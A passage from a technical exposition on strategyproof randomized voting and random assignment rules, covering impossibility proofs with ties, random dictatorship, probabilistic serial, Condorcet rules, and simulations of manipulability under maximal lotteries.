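| 1 | {b,c},{a,d} | {a,d},{b,c} | {a,b},c,d | {c,d},a,b | 1/2 a, 1/2 c |
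| 2 | {b,c},{a,d} | {a,d},{b,c} | {a,b},c,d | c,{a,d},b | c at least 1/2, d 0 |
| 3 | {b,c},{a,d} | {a,d},{b,c} | b,a,{c,d} | c,{a,d},b | c at least 1/2, d 0 |
| 4 | {b,c},{a,d} | {a,d},{b,c} | b,a,{c,d} | c,d,{a,b} | 1/2 b, 1/2 c |
| 5 | {b,c},d,a | {a,d},{b,c} | b,a,{c,d} | c,d,{a,b} | only b or c |
| 6 | {b,c},d,a | d,{a,b},c | b,a,{c,d} | c,d,{a,b} | only b or c; in fact b |
| 7 | {a,c},b,d | {b,d},c,a | {a,b},{c,d} | {c,d},{a,b} | 1/2 b, 1/2 c |
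| 8 | {b,c},d,a | {a,d},b,c | {a,b},{c,d} | {c,d},{a,b} | 1/2 b, 1/2 d |
| 9 | {b,c},d,a | {b,d},c,a | {a,b},{c,d} | {c,d},{a,b} | b |
| 10 | {b,c},d,a | {b,d},c,a | {a,b},{c,d} | c,d,{a,b} | b |
| 11 | {b,c},d,a | {b,d},c,a | b,a,{c,d} | c,d,{a,b} | b |
| 12 | {b,c},d,a | d,{a,b},c | {a,b},{c,d} | c,d,{a,b} | b |
| 13 | {b,c},d,a | d,{a,b},c | {a,b},{c,d} | {c,d},{a,b} | b |

In profile 1, symmetry and efficiency require the rule to return 1/2 a, 1/2 c. Exchanging a with c and b with d only changes who casts which ballot, so a and c must be equally likely, and so must b and d. Shifting any probability from b and d to a and c would help voters 3 and 4 and make no difference to voters 1 and 2, so efficiency rules out b and d. Profiles 7 and 8 are profile 1 with the alternatives renamed.

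In profiles 2 and 3, d has probability 0 because every voter likes a at least as much as d, and voter 3 likes a more. In profile 2, c must have probability at least 1/2, since voter 4 could otherwise gain by casting the ballot from profile 1, so a and b together have probability at most 1/2. Their combined probability cannot be higher in profile 3, or voter 3 would gain in profile 2 by casting the ballot from profile 3.

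Profile 4 is unchanged if we swap b with c and a with d, so c and d together have probability 1/2. Voter 4 could get c with probability at least 1/2 by casting the ballot from profile 3. So c must have probability at least 1/2 in profile 4 too, and by symmetry so must b.

In profile 5, voter 1 could guarantee b or c, their two favourites, by casting their ballot from profile 4. Strategyproofness requires honest voting to do as well, so profile 5 returns only b or c. These are voter 2's two worst alternatives. Voter 2 must not be able to improve on this by casting their ballot from profile 6, so profile 6 also returns only b or c.

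A separate argument leads to profile 9, where voter 1 could secure b or c by moving to profile 7, and voter 2 could secure b or d by moving to profile 8. Honest voting must be as good for both voters, which is possible only if b wins for certain. In profile 10, b still wins. Voter 4 must not gain by moving there from profile 9, which rules out c and d, and a cannot win because b dominates it. In profile 11, voter 3 likes b best and could secure it by moving to profile 10, so b wins again.

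Profile 6 differs from profile 11 only in voter 2's ballot. If c had any chance in profile 6, voter 2, who prefers b to c, could cast the ballot from profile 11 and get b for certain. So b wins in profile 6, and similar steps show that it wins in profiles 12 and 13. But voter 2 likes d best in profile 13, and could cast the ballot from profile 8 to get an even chance of b or d instead of b for certain. That is strictly better for voter 2, so no rule meets all the requirements.

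### Random dictatorship, Condorcet winners and even chances

Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, had proved the theorem with the additional assumption that the rule agrees with uniform random dictatorship whenever each voter has a single favourite. Their proof ends with four voters, who rank the options c, {a, b}, d; b, {a, c}, d; a, d, {b, c}; and b, c, a, d. Random dictatorship chooses a with probability 1/4, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/4. If the last voter claims to like b and c equally, the other assumptions imply that the rule must choose b or c with probability 1/2 each. The lie replaces a 1/4 chance of a with an additional 1/4 chance of c, which this voter prefers to a.

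Condorcet-consistency conflicts with the weak condition even without efficiency, anonymity or neutrality. Brandt and Lederer credit this result to Brandt's work on set-monotonicity. Nine voters and three alternatives are enough to show it. One voter submits each of the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two voters submit each of the rankings {a, b}, c; {b, c}, a; and {a, c}, b, where braces mark ties.

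Some alternative must have a positive probability at this profile. Suppose it is c. Let one of the voters with the ranking {a, b}, c report b, a, c instead. This cannot lower the probability of c, since the voter cares only about that probability and would gain by misreporting. The same holds when the other voter with that ranking makes the same change. But b now beats a by five votes to four and c by four to three, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must elect b with certainty. The probability of c is then zero, which is a contradiction. The same argument excludes a and b.

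Brandt and Lederer prove that, with at least three voters and three alternatives, every even-chance rule that is ex post efficient and weakly SD-strategyproof is *dictatorial* or *bidictatorial*. That is, the winner is always a favourite of one fixed voter or of at least one of two fixed voters. One such rule tosses a coin between two serial dictatorships, one starting with voter 1 and the other with voter 2. Without ties, by contrast, the omninomination rule gives every voter's favourite a chance of winning.

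To see why three voters cannot share this power, call a voter a *weak dictator* if at least one of their favourites always has a positive probability. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 are weak dictators and everyone else is indifferent. Voter 1 ranks a, b, c; voter 2 ranks {a, b}, c; and voter 3 ranks c, {a, b}. Since a dominates b, the rule must draw evenly from a and c. If voter 2 reports b, c, a instead, each alternative is the only favourite of a weak dictator, so the rule must draw evenly from all three. Voter 2 gains because the chance of a or b rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The rest of the proof shows that there is at least one weak dictator and that nobody else's favourites can win unless a weak dictator shares them.

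This theorem does not apply to random serial dictatorship because that rule uses unequal probabilities. Brandt and Lederer leave open whether every ex post efficient and weakly SD-strategyproof rule for ballots with ties elects only alternatives that some voter likes best.

### Assigning objects by lottery

Some problems inherently involve ties. Suppose four people draw lots for four rooms, one each. We can treat this as a vote over the 24 possible allocations. People who care only about their own room are indifferent between the six allocations that give them the same room, even if they rank the rooms strictly. In this vote, random priority, where people pick rooms one at a time in random order, is random serial dictatorship.

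Random priority is inefficient in the same way. If persons 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, d, and persons 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c, then person 1 gets a and c with probability 5/12 each, and b and d with probability 1/12 each. All four would prefer a lottery in which persons 1 and 2 each get a or c with equal probability, and persons 3 and 4 each get b or d with equal probability. For person 1, this raises the chance of a to 1/2, leaves the chance of a or b at 1/2, and removes the chance of d.

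Probabilistic serial produces exactly this lottery. Persons 1 and 2 use up a while persons 3 and 4 use up b, and each pair then shares the object it ranks third. The method is always SD-efficient. Basteck and Ehlers (2026) note in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* that it is also *envy-free*, unlike random priority. Envy-free means that each person's lottery dominates everyone else's by that person's own ranking.

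The drawback is that it fails the strong condition. In the earlier example, persons 1 and 2 rank three objects a, b, c and person 3 ranks them b, c, a. Person 1 can obtain these lotteries:

| Person 1's report | a | b | c | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (truth) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | |
| a, c, b | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | worse |
| b, a, c | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | incomparable |
| b, c, a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | worse |
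| c first | 0 | 0 | 1 | worse |

No lie strictly dominates the truth, so this profile is consistent with the weak condition. The report b, a, c violates the strong condition. The person who submits it takes b while person 3 is competing for it and leaves a, which has less competition, until later.

### What efficient assignment rules out

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that this failure is unavoidable. With at least four people, no assignment method is both SD-efficient and strongly strategyproof while giving the same lottery to people with the same ranking. The theorem would not hold for weak strategyproofness, because probabilistic serial would be a counterexample. For the same reason, Brandl and colleagues' voting theorem does not extend to assignment problems in which people rank the objects strictly.

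Brandl and colleagues report that Kasajima extended the impossibility in 2013 to *single-peaked* rankings, where the objects lie on a line and people like an object less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (Donthu, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 result by Chun and Yun that the impossibility holds with only part of the strong condition. That part requires that if a person reorders a ballot but keeps the same group of objects on top, the group's total probability does not change. This is Gibbard's localizedness, applied to each person's own lottery.

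Ties also make weak SD-strategyproofness restrictive in object assignment. Katta and Sethuraman proved in 2006 that if people may be indifferent between objects, no method can be SD-efficient, envy-free and weakly SD-strategyproof.

When people already own something, it is natural to require that each person's lottery dominate what they own. Donthu and colleagues report that if people own fractions of objects, no method for four or more people combines this guarantee with SD-efficiency and the strong condition. Aziz showed in 2015 that the same holds for the weak condition.

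The outcome is different if each person owns one whole object. Donthu and colleagues require only that no lie raise a person's chance of getting their favourite object. This "top" condition is weaker than the strong condition but neither implies nor follows from the weak one. It forbids some lies that lead to incomparable lotteries, and it allows a lie that improves only the chance of a second choice. Even so, exactly one method meets it, is SD-efficient and never leaves anyone worse off than with their own object. This method is *top trading cycles*, which involves no chance. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite object, people who form a closed circle trade objects, and those who remain repeat the process.

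### Is random priority the only candidate?

Without ties, uniform random dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies strong strategyproofness, ex post efficiency and anonymity. Researchers long wondered whether random priority is the only method that meets similar requirements in assignment problems. Bogomolnaia and Moulin had shown that, with three people and three objects, it is the only method that is strongly strategyproof and ex post efficient and treats people with the same ranking equally.

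In *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) determined for which numbers of people and objects random priority is the only efficient, symmetric and strategyproof method, assuming that everyone prefers any object to none. It is the only one if there are at most three people, or exactly four people and four objects. In all other cases, other methods also have these properties. Basteck and Ehlers had already found some for at least five people and five objects. Basteck notes that one of these dominates random priority at some profiles and gives people objects they rank higher on average.

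To construct a rival, Ben Zaquen and Holzman start with a deterministic method that becomes random priority if we assign people to its roles at random. They change its outcome at a few carefully chosen profiles, without losing efficiency or giving anyone a reason to lie, and then assign the roles at random.

Ties explain why the voting result does not carry over to allocating objects. A person does not care who gets the other objects, so they are indifferent between all allocations that give them the same object. Suppose they swap two neighbouring objects x and y on their ballot. The strong condition requires their chance of getting a third object z to stay the same, but the swap may shift probability among the allocations in which they get z. In a vote without ties, every alternative other than the two swapped must keep its own probability.

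Basteck closes this gap with a stronger requirement, *probabilistic monotonicity*. If an allocation moves up or stays in place in everyone's ranking, its probability must not fall. In votes without ties, this is equivalent to the strong condition. In assignment problems it is stronger than that condition, and random priority is the only rule that satisfies it together with ex post efficiency and equal treatment.

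Random priority also has a drawback when people may prefer nothing to some of the objects. Suppose person 1 accepts only a and c, in that order, person 2 accepts only b and then c, and persons 3 and 4 both accept only b and then a. If persons 1 and 2 choose before the other two, they take a and b, and c goes unused because persons 3 and 4 don't accept it. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders. In 4 other orders, person 1 chooses last and gets nothing because a and c are both gone. So c goes unused with probability 1/6, and person 1, who would accept c, gets nothing with probability 1/6.

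Basteck and Ehlers prove that no method with the same three properties can always keep this kind of waste below 1/6. With four people or three objects, the waste under random priority never exceeds 1/6.

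## Which voters gain from lying, and how often

A rule fails the strong condition if there is any utility function with which a voter could gain by lying, even if such voters are very rare. To distinguish rare cases from common ones, Lederer studies which utility functions allow voters to gain by lying. For a set U of utility functions, a rule is *U-strategyproof* if no voter whose utility function is in U can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking. If U contains every utility function, this is the strong condition, and smaller sets give weaker conditions. Ballots in this section have no ties.

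Most of the results concern *symmetric* sets of utility functions. If such a set contains a function, it also contains every function that assigns the same numbers to the alternatives in a different order. The smallest symmetric sets fix one number for each rank, from u(1) for the favourite alternative to u(m) for the least liked.

### Electing a clear favourite for certain

Under uniform random dictatorship, an alternative can lose even if 99 of 100 voters rank it first. With n voters and k less than n/2, a rule is *k-unanimous* if an alternative is certain to win whenever at least n − k voters rank it first. Jean-Pierre Benoît proved in 2002 that no strongly strategyproof rule is k-unanimous for any k above 0.

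Lederer's rule RDᵏ elects any alternative with at least n − k first places and otherwise uses uniform random dictatorship. If some alternative has n − k first places on the honest ballots, a voter either likes it best or cannot stop it from winning. If no alternative reaches n − k even after the voter lies, the rule is just random dictatorship, under which lying does not help. A lie can therefore help only if exactly n − k − 1 other voters rank first some alternative x that the voter does not like best, so that the false ballot brings x to n − k.

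In that case, honest voting elects x with probability (n − k − 1)/n and y with probability at least 1/n. The other k voters decide the remaining k/n, and at worst they all rank the voter's least favourite alternative, z, first. Lying elects x for certain. It moves a probability of 1/n from y down to x and k/n from z up to x, so the voter's expected utility changes by

(k/n) · [u(x) − u(z)] − (1/n) · [u(y) − u(x)].

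The lie is most tempting when x is the voter's second choice. Lying therefore never pays if

u(1) − u(2) ≥ k · [u(2) − u(m)],

and with three or more alternatives, a voter who violates this inequality gains in the worst case just described.

Suppose there are 11 voters and k = 2, so a candidate with nine first places wins for certain. Eight voters rank b first, two rank c first, and the last voter prefers a to b and b to c. If the last voter is honest, a wins with probability 1/11, b with 8/11 and c with 2/11. If the last voter ranks b first instead, b wins for certain. When this voter's utilities for a, b and c are 10, 3 and 0, honesty gives an expected utility of about 3.09 and lying gives 3. When the utility for b is 4 instead, honesty gives about 3.82 and lying gives 4.

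In general, the voter must value their second choice at no more than 1/(k + 1) of the way from their worst alternative to their best. This limit is one third for k = 2, but if the rule elects any alternative backed by 51 of 101 voters, k is 50 and the limit is 1/51, and few voters prefer their favourite that strongly.

The rule OMNI* avoids this dependence on the number of voters. It is the parameterized omninomination rule that randomizes least: it elects any alternative that more than half of the voters rank first and otherwise draws evenly from all first choices. A lie can help only by adding an alternative to the draw or by giving it a majority. Either pays only if that alternative is better for the voter than the average of the alternatives in the honest draw, which always include the voter's favourite. The hardest case gives the condition

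u(1) − u(2) ≥ Σᵢ [u(2) − u(i)], with i running from 3 to m.

Equivalently, the second choice must be worth no more than the average of all m alternatives. With three alternatives, this holds for any voter who values the second choice at most halfway between the last choice and the first, however large the electorate. The favourite's chance in OMNI*'s draw is at least 1/m, whereas under random dictatorship it can be as low as 1/n, so a voter gives up more by abandoning the favourite under OMNI*.

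Both rules are *rank-based*, meaning the lottery depends only on how many voters rank each alternative in each place. Lederer proves that no rank-based rule can be much better. The next table gives the smallest utility of the favourite at which a voter never gains by lying, when there are five alternatives and the other four have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| k | RDᵏ | OMNI* | Lower limit for rank-based, k-unanimous rules |
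|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

To prove the limit, Lederer constructs several profiles in which the number of voters ranking each alternative in each place is the same from one profile to the next, so a rank-based rule must return the same lottery for all of them. In each profile, a different voter could make x win for certain by moving it from second place to first. If the gap between first and second choices is too small, the rule must already elect x for certain, or one of these voters could gain by lying. Repeating this step shows that x still wins as it loses first places one at a time, until n − k voters rank another alternative first. That alternative must then also win for certain, which is impossible.

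A rule that draws five voters at random and counts only their ballots reaches the limit of 8 for k = 2. It applies random dictatorship if the five ballots have at least four different first choices, and OMNI* otherwise. If all but two voters in the full electorate rank x first, at least three of any five do, so x is certain to win.

Rules that are not rank-based can prevent other voters from gaining by lying. With a computer's help, Lederer found a 1-unanimous rule for four voters and three alternatives under which voters never gain by lying if their second choice is between one third and two thirds of the way up the scale. A rank-based rule can guarantee this only for voters whose second choice is at or below one half. However, voters whose second choice is below one third can gain by lying under the new rule. Suppose two voters rank x first, and the other two have different favourites but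 both rank x second. Then x wins for certain. If one of the last two voters moves x to last place, x's probability falls to 4/7 and that voter's favourite wins with probability 1/7.

### Voters with two near-equal favourites

For any k from 1 to n − 1, uniform random dictatorship guarantees a probability of (n − k)/n to an alternative that n − k voters rank first. Lederer proves that an ex post efficient rule cannot guarantee ε more than this and be strategyproof for voters with

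u(1) − u(2) ≤ (ε/2) · [u(2) − u(3)].

This holds with at least three voters and three alternatives. For example, if the top three utilities are 105, 100 and 0, the inequality holds for ε = 0.1. In that case, an alternative that 60% of the voters rank first cannot be guaranteed a 70% chance. As the gap between the top two utilities shrinks to zero, the best possible guarantee falls to that of random dictatorship.

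An ordinary voter might have utilities like these when choosing between two similar candidates and a third they strongly oppose. That voter would have good reason to support whichever of the two similar candidates is more likely to win.

The random dictatorship theorem can be proved by considering only a few kinds of voters. Arunava Sen showed in 2011 that voters with an arbitrarily large utility gap after their first, second or third choice are enough. According to Lederer, the first two kinds suffice. These results partly answer the complaint that the strong condition depends on contrived utility functions, although the proof still relies on gaps of unlimited relative size.

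### No utilities are safe for Condorcet-consistent rules

The Condorcet rule, which draws uniformly from all alternatives when there is no Condorcet winner, illustrates why the choice of utilities cannot rescue Condorcet-consistency. Consider two profiles with three voters and four alternatives:

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Honest result | Voter 1's lie | Result of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
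| A | a, b, d, c | b, c, d, a | c, a, d, b | uniform lottery | b, a, d, c | b |
| B | a, d, c, b | b, c, a, d | c, a, b, d | c | a, d, b, c | uniform lottery |

In profile A, lying gets voter 1 their second choice instead of the uniform lottery, which benefits them if u(2) is greater than the average of their four utilities. In profile B, lying gets them the uniform lottery instead of their third choice, which benefits them if that average is greater than u(3).

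| Utilities of places 1 to 4 | Average | Lie in profile A | Lie in profile B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1, 0 | 3.25 | loses | gains |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 | gains | gains |
| 10, 9, 8, 0 | 6.75 | gains | loses |

For both lies to fail, the average would have to be at least u(2) and at most u(3). This is impossible because u(2) is greater than u(3).

Lederer's theorem on fixed utilities extends this conclusion to every Condorcet-consistent rule when there are at least four alternatives. The proof compares u(2) and u(m − 1) with the midpoint between u(1) and u(m).

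Suppose that u(2) is above the midpoint of u(1) and u(m). Let three voters rank x, y and z in the orders x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, with all other alternatives between second and last place. Each voter can make their second choice the Condorcet winner by moving it to the top, so an honest ballot must be worth at least u(2) to each voter, or that voter would gain by lying. But each of x, y and z is first on one ballot, second on another and last on the third, so its utilities to the three voters add up to u(1) + u(2) + u(m), which is less than 3u(2). Every other alternative is below second place on all three ballots, so its total is also less than 3u(2). Therefore no lottery can give all three voters an expected utility of at least u(2).

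If u(m − 1) is below the midpoint, Lederer uses a five-voter profile that any one of three voters could bring about by lying. Before each lie, the Condorcet winner is the liar's second-to-last choice, so for the rule to be strategyproof, the lottery after the lie must be worth at most u(m − 1) to each liar. Adding up the three voters' utilities as before shows that every lottery is worth more than this to at least one of them.

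With four or more alternatives, u(m − 1) is below u(2), so every utility function falls under at least one of these cases. Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings extends the proof to any odd number of voters from five up. Doubling the ballots extends it to any even number from ten up, which is why the theorem does not cover six or eight voters.

With three alternatives, u(2) and u(m − 1) are the same number. If that number is exactly at the midpoint, neither case applies, and the Condorcet rule is strategyproof for these equally spaced utilities. A voter cannot make their favourite the Condorcet winner by lying, or dislodge a Condorcet winner that they rank last. Exchanging the uniform lottery for their second choice, or the reverse, brings no gain because the two are worth exactly the same to them.

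If the number of voters is odd, no other Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof for equally spaced utilities. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, but the rule makes a more likely than b. Voters who rank b, c, a then prefer c to the lottery, and if enough of them report c, b, a together, c becomes the Condorcet winner. But voters with the same ranking and utilities cannot gain as a group under a rule that is strategyproof for them individually, because they could change their ballots one at a time without any single change helping them. So a cannot be more likely than b, and by symmetry all three alternatives must be equally likely.

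The result covers very few utility functions, but voters whose utilities are almost equally spaced have little to gain from lying. With utilities of 1, t and 0, the largest possible gain under the Condorcet rule is |2t − 1|/3. For t = 0.51, this is less than 0.007.

### One utility function for every lie, or one for each

Brandt and Lederer proved that the Condorcet rule meets the weak condition for any number of alternatives. This is compatible with Lederer's theorem, which shows that for every utility function, a voter can gain from some lie in some profile. The weak condition requires only that for each lie, there is some utility function with which the voter does not gain. In the table above, the voter with utilities 10, 2, 1, 0 loses from the lie in profile A, and the voter with utilities 10, 9, 8, 0 loses from the lie in profile B.

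Balbuzanov's *convex strategyproofness* lies between these requirements. It lets the utility function depend on the profile but not on the lie.

| Condition | Utility functions for which honesty must be at least as good |
|---|---|
| Strong SD-strategyproofness | all of them, against every lie in every profile |
| U-strategyproofness for a fixed u(1), …, u(m) | these utilities, against every lie in every profile |
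| Convex strategyproofness | for each voter in each profile, at least one function that works against every lie |
| Weak SD-strategyproofness | for each lie, at least one function, which may differ from lie to lie |

Each condition in the table implies those below it. The Condorcet rule meets the convex condition but, with four or more alternatives, fails the one above it. If there is no Condorcet winner, a lie can at best elect the voter's second choice, so honesty is best for someone who values their favourite enough. If there is a Condorcet winner, a lie can at best produce the uniform lottery, so honesty is best for someone who sufficiently dislikes their last choice. Because these are different voters, no fixed utilities make honesty best in both situations.

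Balbuzanov gives an equivalent definition using only lotteries: no random choice among false ballots may produce a lottery that strictly dominates the lottery from the truthful ballot. One direction of the equivalence is easy to prove. If honesty is at least as good as every lie for some utility function, it is also at least as good as any mixture of lies, so no mixture can strictly dominate it.

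For the converse, we can treat lotteries as points in space. The mixtures of the lotteries that the voter's available ballots produce form one convex set, and the points that dominate the truthful lottery form another. If the two sets meet only at the truthful lottery, a plane separates them, and its coefficients are the required utilities. These utilities decrease down the ranking because moving probability to a better alternative always gives a point on the dominating side of the plane.

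Probabilistic serial meets the convex condition. The earlier argument for the weak condition extends to mixtures of lies, because a mixture gives the same chance of the favourite object as honesty only if every lie in it does, and the same reasoning applies to each object further down the ranking.

*Partial strategyproofness*, which Timo Mennle and Sven Seuken developed for random assignment, measures how close a voter's utilities for different alternatives can be before lying might help. The worst alternative is given a utility of 0. A method passes the test for a number r between 0 and 1 if no voter can gain by lying when each alternative has at most r times the utility of the one ranked just above it. In the earlier three-person example of probabilistic serial, lying helps only if the second choice has more than three quarters of the utility of the first, so an r of 3/4 or less rules out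 the gain. RDᵏ passes for every r up to 1/(k + 1).

Partial strategyproofness can also measure how well compromises between methods resist lying. According to Balbuzanov, Mennle and Seuken found that when probabilistic serial is mixed with random priority, putting more weight on random priority widens the range of utility functions for which lying doesn't pay off. Fuhito Kojima and Mihai Manea showed in 2010 that, under probabilistic serial, a person with given utilities cannot gain by lying if there are enough copies of each object.

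### Voters who judge lotteries by quantiles

*Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (Caragiannis, Frank and Roy, 2025) replaces expected utility with a model in which each voter has a number h, at least 0 and below 1. The voter ignores the worst part of a lottery, up to a total probability of h, and judges the lottery by the worst alternative that remains, called its *representative*. For a voter who ranks a first, b second and c third, the representative of the uniform lottery is c if h is below 1/3, b if h is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and a if h is at least 2/3. If b is elected for certain, the representative is b for every h.

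One lottery stochastically dominates another exactly when its representative is at least as good as the other's for every h. This follows from the earlier picture with one shared random draw r, because the representative for h is the alternative that the lottery elects when r = 1 − h. A rule that is strategyproof for every h therefore meets the strong condition.

For particular values of h, much more is possible. With three alternatives, Caragiannis and colleagues find the following:

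- If every h is below 1/3, every efficient and strategyproof rule amounts to a fixed dictatorship. Some alternative always has probability at least 1/3, and electing it for certain is at least as good for everyone as the lottery.
- If every h is at least 1/3 but below 1/2, other rules exist when there are more than two voters.
- If every h is at least 1/2 but below 2/3, a coin toss between the two alternatives with the most first places is efficient and strategyproof.
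- If every h is at least 2/3, the uniform lottery is efficient and strategyproof, since every voter judges it by their favourite.

Here "efficient" means that no other lottery gives some voter a better representative and nobody a worse one. The last result depends heavily on how voters are assumed to compare lotteries. Someone who considers a 1/3 chance of their favourite as good as certainty has no reason to lie, but few people are likely to see lotteries this way.

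The coin-toss rule fails even the weak condition. Suppose a has five first places, b and c have three each, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of c, so the toss is between a and c. If a voter with the ranking a, b, c votes for b instead, a and b have four first places each and c has three, so the toss is between a and b. For this voter, the new lottery strictly dominates the honest one. However, if the voter's h is between 1/2 and 2/3, they are indifferent, because a is the representative of both lotteries.

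### How often maximal lotteries are manipulable

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018; expanded journal version 2022), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, used simulations to estimate in how many profiles some voter can gain by lying. They compared ordinary maximal lotteries, which use the size of each majority, with an *unweighted* variant that uses only the winner of each majority comparison. In the earlier profile where the ordinary version gives 3/5 a, 1/5 b and 1/5 c, the unweighted version gives all three the same probability.

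Brandl and colleagues tested every possible lie in 2,000 random profiles for each combination of three to six alternatives and various odd numbers of voters from 3 to 29. They drew the profiles from the *impartial anonymous culture* model, in which every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. They counted a profile as manipulable if some voter could lie and obtain a lottery that strictly dominates the one from voting honestly, which violates the weak condition.

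One theorem shows that if there is a Condorcet winner, no voter can get a strictly dominating lottery by lying under either version. Another shows that if every alternative loses some majority comparison and every possible ranking appears on at least one ballot, some voter can manipulate the ordinary version. For large odd electorates, the share of manipulable profiles should therefore approach the share without a Condorcet winner.

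The simulations confirmed this, and the shares came close to their limits fairly quickly. The pattern appeared even with five alternatives and 29 voters, too few to cover all 120 possible rankings. In separate simulations with five alternatives and 501 voters, 24.8% of profiles had no Condorcet winner. For three alternatives, the limit is 1/16, or 6.25%.

With five alternatives, the unweighted version was manipulable much less often than the ordinary version, and the frequency fell as the electorate grew. A single voter can change which alternative wins a majority comparison only if the margin is one vote. Ignoring the size of majorities can also produce poor lotteries. In an example with 100 voters, 49 rank the alternatives c, a, b; 48 rank them a, b, c; and three rank them b, c, a. Although 97 voters prefer a to b, the unweighted version gives b a probability of 1/3, compared with 0.04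 under the ordinary version.

To measure randomization, Brandl and colleagues drew 100,000 profiles for each combination of 3, 5, 11 or 21 alternatives and seven electorate sizes from 3 to 501. With an odd number of voters, a maximal lottery always gives positive probability to an odd number of alternatives. For ordinary maximal lotteries and 501 voters, the shares were:

| Alternatives | One possible winner | Three possible winners | Five or more |
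|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% |
| 11 | 48.3% | 43.9% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 30.9% | 47.8% | 21.3% |

Even with 21 alternatives, ordinary maximal lotteries had an average of only 2.87 possible winners, compared with 3.18 for the unweighted version. Brandl and colleagues also measured Shannon entropy, which is zero when the winner is certain and highest for a uniform lottery. The ordinary version had considerably lower entropy because it tends to divide the probability less evenly.

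### From manipulable profiles to real voters

Random profiles of this kind have a Condorcet winner less often than real elections do. Brandl and colleagues cite a 2011 review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that elections without a Condorcet winner occur but are probably not widespread. They therefore treat their figures as upper bounds on manipulability and randomization.

For manipulability, this holds only for lies that produce a strictly dominating lottery. In the earlier profile with the ballots a, c, b; b, c, a; and c, a, b, the first voter can lie to replace a certain win for c with the uniform lottery, under both maximal lotteries and the Condorcet rule. The simulations would count this profile as not manipulable, although some voters with the first voter's ranking would gain from the lie. A count based on expected utility could therefore be higher, but it would require an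 assumption about voters' utilities as well as their rankings.

The count also leaves out the size of the gain. In the earlier profile with two ballots a, b, c, two ballots b, c, a and one ballot c, a, b, a voter who ranks b, c, a could lie to move a probability of 2/5 from a to c. If each of the five ballots is replaced by 1,001 copies, the same lie moves only 2/5,005, or about 0.0004. The simulations count both profiles equally as manipulable, but hardly anybody would find the lie worth the effort in the larger one.

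A profile counts as manipulable if even one voter could gain by lying, and the computer checks this by trying every false ballot against the known ballots of everyone else. Real voters can learn how others will vote only from polls, if at all. They may misjudge which lie would help, and may prefer to vote honestly anyway. But they can also coordinate, and a group can change majorities that no single member could. The simulations measure how often at least one fully informed voter could gain by lying. Estimating how often people would lie requires data on what voters know and how they behave.
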